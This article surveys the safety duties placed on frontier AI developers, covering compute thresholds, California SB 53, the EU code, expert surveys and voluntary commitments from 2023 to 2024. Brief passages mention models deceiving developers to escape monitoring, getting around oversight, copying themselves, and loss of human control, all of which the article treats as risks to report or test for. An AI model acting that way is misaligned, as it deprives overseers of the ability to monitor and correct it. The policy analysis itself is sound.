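# Safety measures expected of companies that develop advanced AI

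## Which AI systems, companies and risks the obligations concern

Governments and researchers expect a growing number of safety measures from companies that develop the most capable AI models. They want these companies to test models for dangerous abilities, decide in advance how much risk is too much, protect models from theft and misuse, let outsiders check their work, and report what goes wrong. Many of the companies have promised to do these things, in their own policies and at international summits. The European Union and California have since made some of these measures legal duties. Almost all of the measures concern a narrow class of AI systems, the few companies able to build them, and harms on the scale of a disaster.

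An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and answer questions in many fields. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Most of the obligations fall on developers, the companies that train the models, rather than on the far more numerous businesses that build products on someone else's model.

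### Where the frontier begins

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training a model, to decide which models are close enough to the most advanced to be covered. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for this on the grounds that larger training runs have produced more capable models, and that more capable models can do more damage. Skills such as automated hacking help attackers as well as defenders, and people rely more on a capable model, so its failures do more harm.

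The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *California SB 53* (2025) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and counts any later fine-tuning (a smaller round of further training) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A developer above California's threshold must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. If the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, which is a policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks.

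Compute is a practical measure for lawmakers because it is a single number that a developer knows roughly before training starts. It is harder for outsiders to verify, since laboratories usually keep it secret. California's Department of Technology must weigh simplicity, early certainty and whether outsiders can verify the answer when it reviews the law's definitions each year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027.

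The larger problem is that the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ about two years later at the slow end of that range, and less than seven months later at the fast end. Developers can also add capability without much more training. One way is to let a model compute for longer during inference, when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing compute regime counts training and none attaches a duty to inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, in which a developer uses a strong model to train a cheaper one, and notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Counting fine-tuning, as California does, therefore adds little to the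 total, even when the fine-tuning changes what the model can do.

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post by the pseudonymous backslashN (2026), so it is comparable with California's count. Most of those models would therefore seem to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, though a reply to the post rightly noted that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. McCandlish said that Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June, which it expects to cover more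 of its own models than of most competitors'.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because as training budgets grow, many models that are no longer near the frontier exceed it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed a fixed threshold like the European one by the end of 2028.

The other way to set the threshold is by what a model can do. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies adopted a definition of frontier AI as general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition moves with the field, and it covers a capable model even if the model needed little compute. But a developer can't learn what a model can do until there is something to test, and the tests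 are unreliable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, stop telling strong models apart within years or even months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, showed in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit on the compute a model may use during a test changes its measured ability, so the same model could fall below a threshold when the limit is low and above it when the limit is high. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

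Some company scientists want a measure that depends less on which test is chosen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but does not account for the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

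Compute therefore seems defensible as a first filter but hard to defend as the only one. According to *Beyond Training*, even writers who favour compute thresholds accept that regulators also need capability tests and monitoring after release.

### The harms in view

California's SB 53 is unusually exact about severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of three forms, which closely match the risks named in most commitments.

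One risk the law covers is expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Companies worry most about the biological and chemical kinds. The fear is that a model could guide a novice through work that used to require an expert. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help of this sort.

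Criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their cyberattack operations, according to company security analyses cited by Bengio and colleagues. California's definition is narrower than the usual one, since it covers attacks that the model itself carries out without meaningful human oversight, along with conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

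Loss of human control means that a model acts in ways its developer or user cannot stop or correct. It is the least familiar of the severe risks and the hardest to test for. California requires developers to report when a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Several companies approach the problem by focusing on a related ability, automating AI research, because models that build their successors could advance faster than people can supervise them. OpenAI's framework lists AI self-improvement alongside biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity.

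The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a fourth risk that companies must address, the harmful manipulation of people, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Google's framework also covers this risk.

Most of the harms these lists omit are common, spread out or social. Bengio and colleagues find that company frameworks give less emphasis to unlawful surveillance and to sexual imagery made without the subject's consent, though such imagery is already being made. A few companies cover more of these harms, such as Nvidia, whose framework includes unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere, whose framework includes child sexual exploitation. None of the twelve frameworks that Bengio and colleagues tabulate lists job losses as a covered risk. In Europe, early drafts of the code included infringement of fundamental rights, according to the law firm Gilbert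 + Tobin, but the final list of specified risks does not. Developers who sign must still look for other systemic risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. One defence of the narrow focus is that other laws deal with everyday harms, while few existing laws anticipate a model that helps build a weapon. But it also means that a company can follow its safety framework fully and still cause considerable harm.

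### One model from plan to monitoring

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can do much of the safety work before a frontier model exists. They can identify how the model could cause harm, decide how much risk to accept, and predict which safeguards it will need by using scaling laws, which relate the size of a training run to the resulting model's abilities. Only measurement and an open-ended search for surprises have to wait for the model itself. The paper favors early preparation because it does not delay a finished product.

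During training, the developer can remove harmful material from the data and test unfinished versions. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Security also begins during training, since a thief can copy the model's weights as soon as they exist.

The company then uses Heron internally to write code and help with research. This internal deployment can last for months without the public knowing about the model. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that charts Anthropic published in December 2026 included three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the November model scored well above the strongest Claude model on sale. Many measures do not yet apply at this stage. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third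 party, so the public report on Heron is not yet due. The law does require a large developer to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and to send the state summaries of its assessments, normally every three months.

Most of the measures apply at release. The company runs its final dangerous-capability evaluations, has testers attack the safeguards (red-teaming), decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and publishes a system card describing the tests and their results. It also chooses how to release the model. If Heron runs only on the company's own servers, staff can filter requests and close abusers' accounts, but the company loses most of that control once it publishes the weights.

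After release, the developer watches for misuse and reports serious incidents. Heron's test results also become outdated, because users connect the model to new tools or let it compute for longer, and either change may reveal abilities that the original tests missed. If the developer substantially modifies Heron, the duties that come with release apply again.

### A cycle from aviation and nuclear power

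The steps in Heron's case follow a routine that high-risk industries developed for rare disasters. Campos and colleagues adapt it to AI as four activities: identifying the risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

Developers identify a risk by describing, step by step, how harm would come about. Engineers at nuclear plants do this with event trees, which trace a first failure forward to its consequences, and fault trees, which trace an accident back to its possible causes. For Heron, a path might begin with a criminal group using the model to find a flaw in widely used software and end with a hospital network out of action. Experts then estimate how likely and how severe each step is, test whether Heron can perform its part, and compare the result with the level of risk the company has agreed to accept. If the risk is too high, the company treats it, for example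 by restricting access or training the model to refuse. Governance determines who does this work and who checks it. Campos and colleagues want a named owner for every risk, oversight by the board of directors, and an audit function independent enough to challenge decisions. Under the EU code, as CSET describes it, developers repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable.

The analogy is weaker when it comes to who defines "acceptable" risk. In aviation, a regulator does. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. AI developers mostly decide for themselves, and Bengio and colleagues note that the developers' frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical limit on risk.

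A second difficulty, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), is that established risk management starts from a product's intended use, and a general-purpose model has no settled use. Most organisations also do not list its possible misuses systematically. Existing AI standards help little, because their drafters mainly had in mind systems built for one task. The cycle is still of some use for AI, but these problems mean that a company can go through all four activities and still have little idea how large the remaining risk is.

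### Policies, promises, codes, standards and statutes

How firmly any of these measures binds a developer depends on who wrote the rule and what happens to a company that breaks it.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The developer | Criticism, unless a law makes the policy enforceable |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often together with governments | Damage to reputation, but no legal penalty |
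| Code of practice | Experts, under a public authority | The company must show in some other way that it obeys the underlying law |
| Industry standard | A standards body | Nothing by itself, though contracts and laws may require compliance |
| Statute | A legislature | Penalties or court action |

Safety frameworks are company policies with various names, including "preparedness framework", "responsible scaling policy" and "frontier safety framework" (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility that lawmakers will later "codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*,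 Associated Press, 2026).

The EU's code of practice exists to help developers show that they comply with the AI Act, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *EU AI Act* (2025). Companies choose whether to sign it, but unlike a voluntary commitment, it is tied to a law that they must obey even if they don't sign. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, drawing on input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to Asianet Newsable. Standards, such as the general risk-management standard ISO 31000, come from bodies like the International Organization for Standardization and gain force when a law or contract refers to them.

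California's SB 53 requires each large developer to write its own framework covering topics the law prescribes, and to explain how the framework incorporates national and international standards. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the company fails to follow its framework, so the company largely decides how strict its own legal duty will be. It may also revise the framework, provided that it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days.

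## What surveyed experts say developers should do

Developers largely decide what goes into their own safety frameworks, so outsiders need a separate standard of good practice to judge them by. The most prominent attempt to collect one from experts is *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, which dates from spring 2023, before the European and Californian laws had passed. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, asked 92 experts about fifty things that leading AI companies might do.

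### Fifty statements and 51 replies

The questions were about companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The researchers counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and added Microsoft and Meta because they do similar work. Respondents rated statements that these companies "should" do something on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (+2), or said that they didn't know. Twenty statements were optional, so some results come from as few as 36 people. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds per statement for anyone who answered all fifty.

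The researchers hand-picked the 92 people for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May. Of these, 25 worked at AI companies. Academia and civil society each accounted for 13 respondents according to the paper's text, but 11 according to its tables. Thirty-three respondents agreed to be named, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Toby Ord. Of those 33, eleven listed Google DeepMind as their employer, one listed Anthropic, and none listed OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta.

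Support was very broad. On average 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. Seven measures won the agreement of 50 of the 51 respondents, or 98%:

- assessing a model's risks before release
- testing it for dangerous capabilities
- commissioning an outside audit of the model
- commissioning external red teams
- restricting how people can use powerful models
- monitoring released systems and their uses
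- reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it

Even among these seven, enthusiasm varied. Some 92% strongly agreed with assessing risks before release, against 75% for reviewing research.

Only one measure failed to win a majority, with 42% agreeing that a company should notify its rivals before releasing a powerful model. Disagreement was highest, at 16%, over a proposal that companies should not release models much more capable than any that already exist, and 15% objected to letting researchers from rival companies examine a model before release. Other low scores reflect uncertainty more than opposition. A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, the practice of handling all of an organisation's risks in one system, and the researchers attributed this to their own wording.

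Company staff gave higher scores on average (1.54) than people in civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). The test for this difference treated every rating as a separate observation, although each person gave dozens, so the gap is less certain than it looks. No single statement showed a statistically significant difference between the groups. Still, company staff gave lower scores than everyone else to pausing the development of a dangerous model (1.36 against 1.91) and to notifying a government before release (0.55 against 1.23). They gave much higher scores to scrutiny by rival companies' researchers (1.22 against 0.25). The groups were small, so some of these gaps may be due to chance, but employees could plausibly be wary of measures that stop their work or involve the state.

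### Agreement in principle

In May 2025 the Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, published two anonymous evaluations of the survey. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), who managed the evaluations, summarised them in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. Both reviewers thought the survey was valuable but doubted that it showed as much consensus as it seemed to.

The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) warns that the survey's sample may contain too many people who already favoured strict safety rules. Schuett and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, but their paper had conceded much of this. They admitted a likely bias towards experts they knew, and suggested that later surveys add safety engineers and people from aviation and nuclear power. They also argued that the field was so small that 92 people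 made up a large part of its leading experts. That is a fair defence if the aim is to learn what AI safety specialists think, but it helps less with whether the measures are worth their cost, because people who chose this field are likely to put a high value on safety.

The choice of statements may also have raised the scores. Schuett and colleagues took some of them from what companies already did or planned to do, and the second reviewer pointed out that company staff would naturally agree with their own employers' practices. This could partly explain why company staff gave the highest scores on average.

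The most serious criticism, made in the *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*, is that the survey's statements mostly capture "agreement in principle" and don't make respondents weigh the trade-offs of real decisions. One reviewer asked whether respondents would still support red-teaming or outside audits if these significantly delayed a product. Schuett and colleagues had suspected that abstract wording raised agreement, but called this "a feature, not a bug" because later work could turn popular ideas into precise rules.

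Their own data suggest that support does weaken as proposals become more specific. 82% strongly agreed that companies should place suitable safety restrictions on powerful models, compared with 49% for releasing a model in stages and 45% for checking customers' identities. Only 45% strongly agreed with offering powerful models solely through an interface that the company controls, even though respondents were asked merely whether companies should "strongly consider" it.

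In the survey, 92% of respondents agreed that companies should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Respondents who agreed with this could still disagree about whether a particular model was dangerous enough. The survey also didn't specify when companies should adopt each practice, so some respondents may have been thinking of the next year and others of the period just before AGI.

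Schuett and colleagues also held a workshop where 21 of the invited experts discussed obstacles to common practices. The survey's scores, which ranged from −2 to +2, did not measure these obstacles. A company might accept lower profits for more safety only if its rivals did the same. Competition law might forbid some of this cooperation, and if a company disclosed a risk it had identified, the disclosure might later be used against it in court.

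One reviewer also thought the paper's conclusion that companies "need to improve their risk management practices" went too far. A survey about what companies should do can't establish what they do. But Schuett and colleagues had other grounds for the conclusion, since they had searched public information for signs of board risk committees, chief risk officers and internal audit teams at these companies and found none.

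### Which measures experts expect to work

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked experts a different question, whether a measure would effectively reduce risk. They approached 303 people, and 76 completed the survey. The sample was almost the reverse of the earlier one, with 41% from academia, 40% from non-profits and 8% (six people) from industry. It included specialists in critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons and discrimination as well as AI safety.

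The list of 27 measures came from a literature review and a workshop. Respondents rated how well each would work against four kinds of risk in the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors; harm to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and harmful bias. They then chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. Uuk and colleagues used both sets of answers to pick eight priorities. For each measure, the range below runs from the risk where the fewest respondents expected it to work to the risk where the most did.

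| Measure | Respondents who expected it to reduce risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| Outside review of how the company tests its models | 63–83% |
| Outside audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Risk committees, chief risk officers and similar structures | 59–79% |
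| Limits set by a third party that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |
| Filtering what users ask and what the model answers | 51–84% |

Almost two-thirds of respondents included outside audits in the combined list, more than chose any other measure. Whistleblower protection was not among the fifty statements in the 2023 survey, although one respondent suggested adding it.

Nearly all experts can consider a measure reasonable without many of them expecting it to achieve much. In the 2023 survey, nobody disagreed that companies should check customers' identities before giving them access to powerful models. In the later survey, these checks scored relatively low on effectiveness, and more respondents called them infeasible than any other measure, though only 9% did so.

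These percentages probably overstate how well the measures would work in practice, because Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that each one was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. Those assumptions are demanding, and only 5% of the 350 foreign policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be too optimistic. They also warn that respondents who thought a measure would work did not necessarily want companies to adopt it, since the survey did not ask about costs.

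The evidence on feasibility is even weaker. Uuk and colleagues report that at least 91% of respondents thought each measure technically feasible, but that figure includes everyone who did not choose "not feasible". Only 24 people commented on feasibility, and they had doubts about several measures. Some questioned whether anyone can forecast a model's risks before training it. Others thought "unlearning", which is meant to remove a dangerous ability from a trained model, was still too immature.

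Assessments before release, outside audits and incident reporting were still popular in the second survey, where company staff made up a small part of the sample. The second survey does not independently confirm the first, however, because Noemi Dreksler helped write both papers, at least three people answered both surveys, and the later list drew many of its measures from the earlier one.

### Surveys since 2025

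The largest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), is mainly about risks. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and may then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

Participants rated how responsible seven groups were for dealing with each of 24 risks. Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks, as did the group made up of governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3. One participant compared developers to social media platforms, and said platforms should be more responsible for misinformation than the individuals who share it.

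Saeri and colleagues also asked experts how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the average estimate was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. If they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, the average fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 17% to 7% for the effects of competition between developers.

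The estimates are uncertain. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030, though they used a far stricter definition of catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often rate extreme outcomes as likelier than skilled forecasters do. The fall from 21.5% to 12% also can't be attributed to any particular measure, because the survey left "pragmatic" efforts undefined and each participant may have imagined a different set. Saeri and colleagues say they did not ask which measures work, and they recommend a separate Delphi study to find out.

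Other recent work is mostly about what researchers should study. Participants in the *Expert Survey* (2025) on AI reliability and security agreed closely that finding ways to detect abilities that earlier tests missed is important, though only 16 people rated that item. This suggests that specialists who want companies to test for dangerous capabilities also think the tests need improvement. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which grew out of a scientific meeting that May, is also about research priorities. Its mix of contributors is unusual and includes people from Huawei, Fudan University and Japan's AI Safety Institute.

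In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of the AI experts surveyed said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work slows progress and wastes time. But none of these later studies asks whether experts would still support a list of company duties if they were told what companies would have to give up to meet them, which is the question the Unjournal's reviewers found missing in 2023.

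### Pausing, licensing and open release

Most surveyed experts accept that a company should stop if it makes certain discoveries. Support seems weaker when a proposal specifies who decides. In a 2023 survey, 92% backed a pause, while between 51% and 78% of Uuk and colleagues' respondents thought a halt triggered by a limit set by a third party would reduce risk. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so the comparison is only suggestive.

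A general slowdown is harder to agree on, because it depends on what rivals do. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace at the 2026 World Economic Forum but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible. It also predicts that a survey of American and Chinese experts on how to address AI risks would currently find no clear majority. Some people outside the field also seem uneasy about the present pace. For *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners, including retired generals and former under secretaries. Of these, 61% put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the limit they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI.

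Licensing would require a company to get a government's permission before training or releasing a model. Neither of the two surveys of safety measures covered licensing, so they aren't evidence that experts support or oppose it. The closest statements in 2023 were about registering large training runs with a government, which 78% supported, and notifying a government before releasing a model, which 73% supported. Both measures are much weaker than licensing, and company staff were less supportive of both than other respondents.

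In 2023, 84% of surveyed experts agreed that companies should not publish the weights of powerful models unless they can show that doing so is safe enough. Another 14% disagreed, one of the largest shares to oppose any statement in the survey. What this recommendation would require in practice depends on what counts as showing that release is safe, which the survey did not define.

Of the measures in the table, audits have been worked out in the most detail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is a long paper on how outsiders should assess a frontier company's safety and security practices. The details of most other measures have not been settled.

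| Measure | Companies should do it (Schuett and colleagues) | It would reduce risk (Uuk and colleagues) | Where experts split, or what the surveys left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | 98% | 70–86% | Whether a company can judge its own model fairly |
| Outside audits of models | 98% | 62–87% | How much access auditors get, and what happens if a model fails |
| Reporting safety incidents | 96% | 70–91% | Who receives the reports, and how to avoid flooding them |
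| Pausing development | 92% | 51–78% | What triggers a pause, and who decides |
| No open release unless shown to be safe | 84% | Not among the top eight | What counts as safe enough; 14% disagreed |
| Registering large training runs | 78% | Not among the top eight | Which government body; company staff were less keen |
| Treating internal use like public release | 78% | Not asked | How far the same checks should apply |
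| Notifying a government before release | 73% | Not asked | Company staff were less keen |
| Not releasing models far beyond existing ones | 57% | Not asked | 16% disagreed, the most for any statement |
| Notifying rival companies before release | 42% | Not asked | 29% were neutral and 16% didn't know |
| Government licences | Not asked | Not asked | Whether experts want them at all |

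## How companies' promises have been made at summits and with governments

Some of the measures that experts endorsed in the spring of 2023 soon became public promises. That July, the White House announced the first joint safety commitments from AI companies, and governments have since gathered more, mostly at international summits. The latest text came out at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026. Companies usually help write these promises, and the wording determines how demanding they are.

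### How a promise is produced

Competing companies need someone to bring them together, and this has usually been a government. The White House did so in 2023, Britain and South Korea in 2024, and France in November 2026. King Charles III brought companies together in September 2026, and his "unique convening power" made the meeting possible, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The foundation, a British charity that hosts private talks between leaders, ran the discussions.

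The host and the companies then settle the wording in private. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (2026) quotes the King as saying that the talks in his case had involved "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". The King did not say what the disagreement was about. The qualifiers in a final text may hint at what companies would not accept. The Seoul commitments of 2024 use "as appropriate" four times, softening the duties to assess risks during training, take account of test results, consult governments about risk limits and give governments confidential details.

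Neither the Seoul commitments nor the Paris Call of November 2026 sets a penalty for companies that refuse to join. Google and Meta agreed to the Seoul commitments but did not sign the Paris Call. At Seoul, the two host governments announced which companies had agreed, while in Paris, chief executives signed alongside heads of government.

Few of the promises have deadlines. The Seoul text gave companies until the next summit, less than nine months away, to publish a safety framework. The White House accord of September 2026 had no deadlines until December, and LaCasse notes that nobody knows what happens to a company that misses them. Checks on whether companies keep their promises are even rarer, because none of the texts from 2023 onwards creates a body to inspect them. Companies mostly report on themselves, and outsiders compare the reports with the promises.

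### The first promises, in 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains eight promises. Seven companies made them in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They said they would:

- have their own staff and outside experts red-team new models
- work towards sharing information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal staff
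- reward outsiders who find and report flaws
- help users recognise sound and images that AI has generated
- publish reports on what each major new model can and can't do
- give priority to research on bias, privacy and other risks to society
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

Some of these promises are fairly exact. To protect unreleased weights, a company must limit access to people whose jobs require it and run a programme to detect insider threats. Red teams must look at weapons, hacking, models that control physical systems, models that copy themselves, and bias. Other promises commit companies to very little. Companies need only "work toward" sharing information about dangers, and the last promise on the list is closer to a business plan than to a safety measure.

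The scope was also narrow. Where the promises mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which the text illustrates with GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, this exempts a company whose models only match those of its rivals. The promises on red-teaming and public reports concern public releases, so they do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

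The list leaves out four of the seven measures that nearly every respondent to Schuett and colleagues' survey had supported a couple of months earlier: outside audits of models, restrictions on how people use them, monitoring after release, and review of research before publication. It also doesn't specify what a company must do after a bad test result. The introduction mentions a duty to make sure products are safe before release, but none of the eight promises makes this a rule, so a company could keep all eight and still release a model that it had found helped people build weapons.

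The White House called the commitments "only a first step" and said that managing the risks would take new laws, oversight and enforcement. The companies intended their promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

Before its summit at Bletchley Park that November, Britain instead asked leading companies to publish their own safety policies. It also issued a guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, to nine kinds of practice that the policies might cover. Several of these were already on the American list. One practice not on that list is "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance which levels of dangerous ability would require stronger safeguards, and what those safeguards would be. Britain's approach made it easier to see how companies differed, but each company could decide what to include in its policy.

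At Bletchley, four major developers also agreed to let governments test their systems before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. But Politico reported the following April that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) the promised access. The governments at the summit, including those of the United States and China, signed a separate declaration about the risks of frontier AI, which placed no specific duties on companies.

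The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large industrial democracies, had published a code of conduct two days before Bletchley opened. The code came out of talks known as the Hiroshima process, after the city where the G7 leaders had met in May. It lists eleven actions for any organisation that develops advanced AI, and most of them overlap with the White House promises. Its additions include watching for incidents and misuse after release, disclosing risk-management policies, helping to develop technical standards, and protecting personal data and intellectual property in training material. The code rules out building systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights, but it sets no threshold for when a risk becomes substantial.

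Governments wrote the Hiroshima code and addressed it to developers, so at first there was no list of companies that had accepted it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) partly filled this gap in February 2025 by opening a reporting scheme. Participating organisations answer a common questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. This makes companies easier to compare, but the information still comes from the companies themselves.

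### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, remain the most detailed joint promise. Sixteen companies initially agreed to them. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty.

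The Seoul text keeps what the White House had obtained. Its opening lists eight "current best practices", and they are the eight American promises in the same order and in much the same words. It then adds three "outcomes" that companies undertake to deliver:

- They identify, assess and manage risks when they develop and deploy frontier models.
- They are accountable for doing so safely, which means assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources.
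- They are suitably transparent to outsiders, including governments.

Under the first outcome, which contains most of the substance, a company promises to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. It also promises to monitor how close each model is to the thresholds, and to describe the safeguards that will keep risks below them and the process it will follow if a model reaches one. It will continue developing or deploying a model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can achieve this, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

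Suppose a company decides it could not tolerate a model that enables a novice to make a dangerous virus, and its tests then show that a new model has the necessary knowledge. The model need not cross the threshold, because the threshold in the Seoul text applies to the risk that remains after safeguards. The company can train the model to refuse requests for this knowledge, filter what users ask, and restrict who gets access. It can then assess the risk again and release the model if it concludes that the remaining risk is low enough. The promise to stop applies only if the company concludes that no measures would reduce the risk enough.

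The same company therefore sets the thresholds, measures the risk, judges the safeguards and decides whether to proceed. It could hardly break the promise knowingly without first admitting that its own safeguards had failed. Leaving so much to companies had some justification in 2024, when there was no agreed way to measure these risks, and the text refers to "the evolving state of the science". The text also contains a few modest constraints. Thresholds should be defined with input from "trusted actors", and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them, which ought to rule out thresholds too vague to test.

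Even with that much discretion, the promise goes further than anything in the American list. It connects a test result to a decision, and it covers development as well as release, so a company that took it literally might have to stop training a model it never meant to sell.

The other two outcomes are looser. Companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share this information with trusted actors such as their home governments, as appropriate. They must explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and the public help to assess their risks and their adherence to their own frameworks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. A company may also change its whole approach later if it publishes the change and its reasons.

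On the last day of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to try to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI before the next summit, according to the law firm Freshfields. The United States and Britain were among them, but China was not. Shared thresholds would have allowed outsiders to hold every company to the same limit. British officials seemed content, at least in public, with the existing agreements. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the trouble over access for testers, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

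### The Chinese commitments and the summits in Paris and New Delhi

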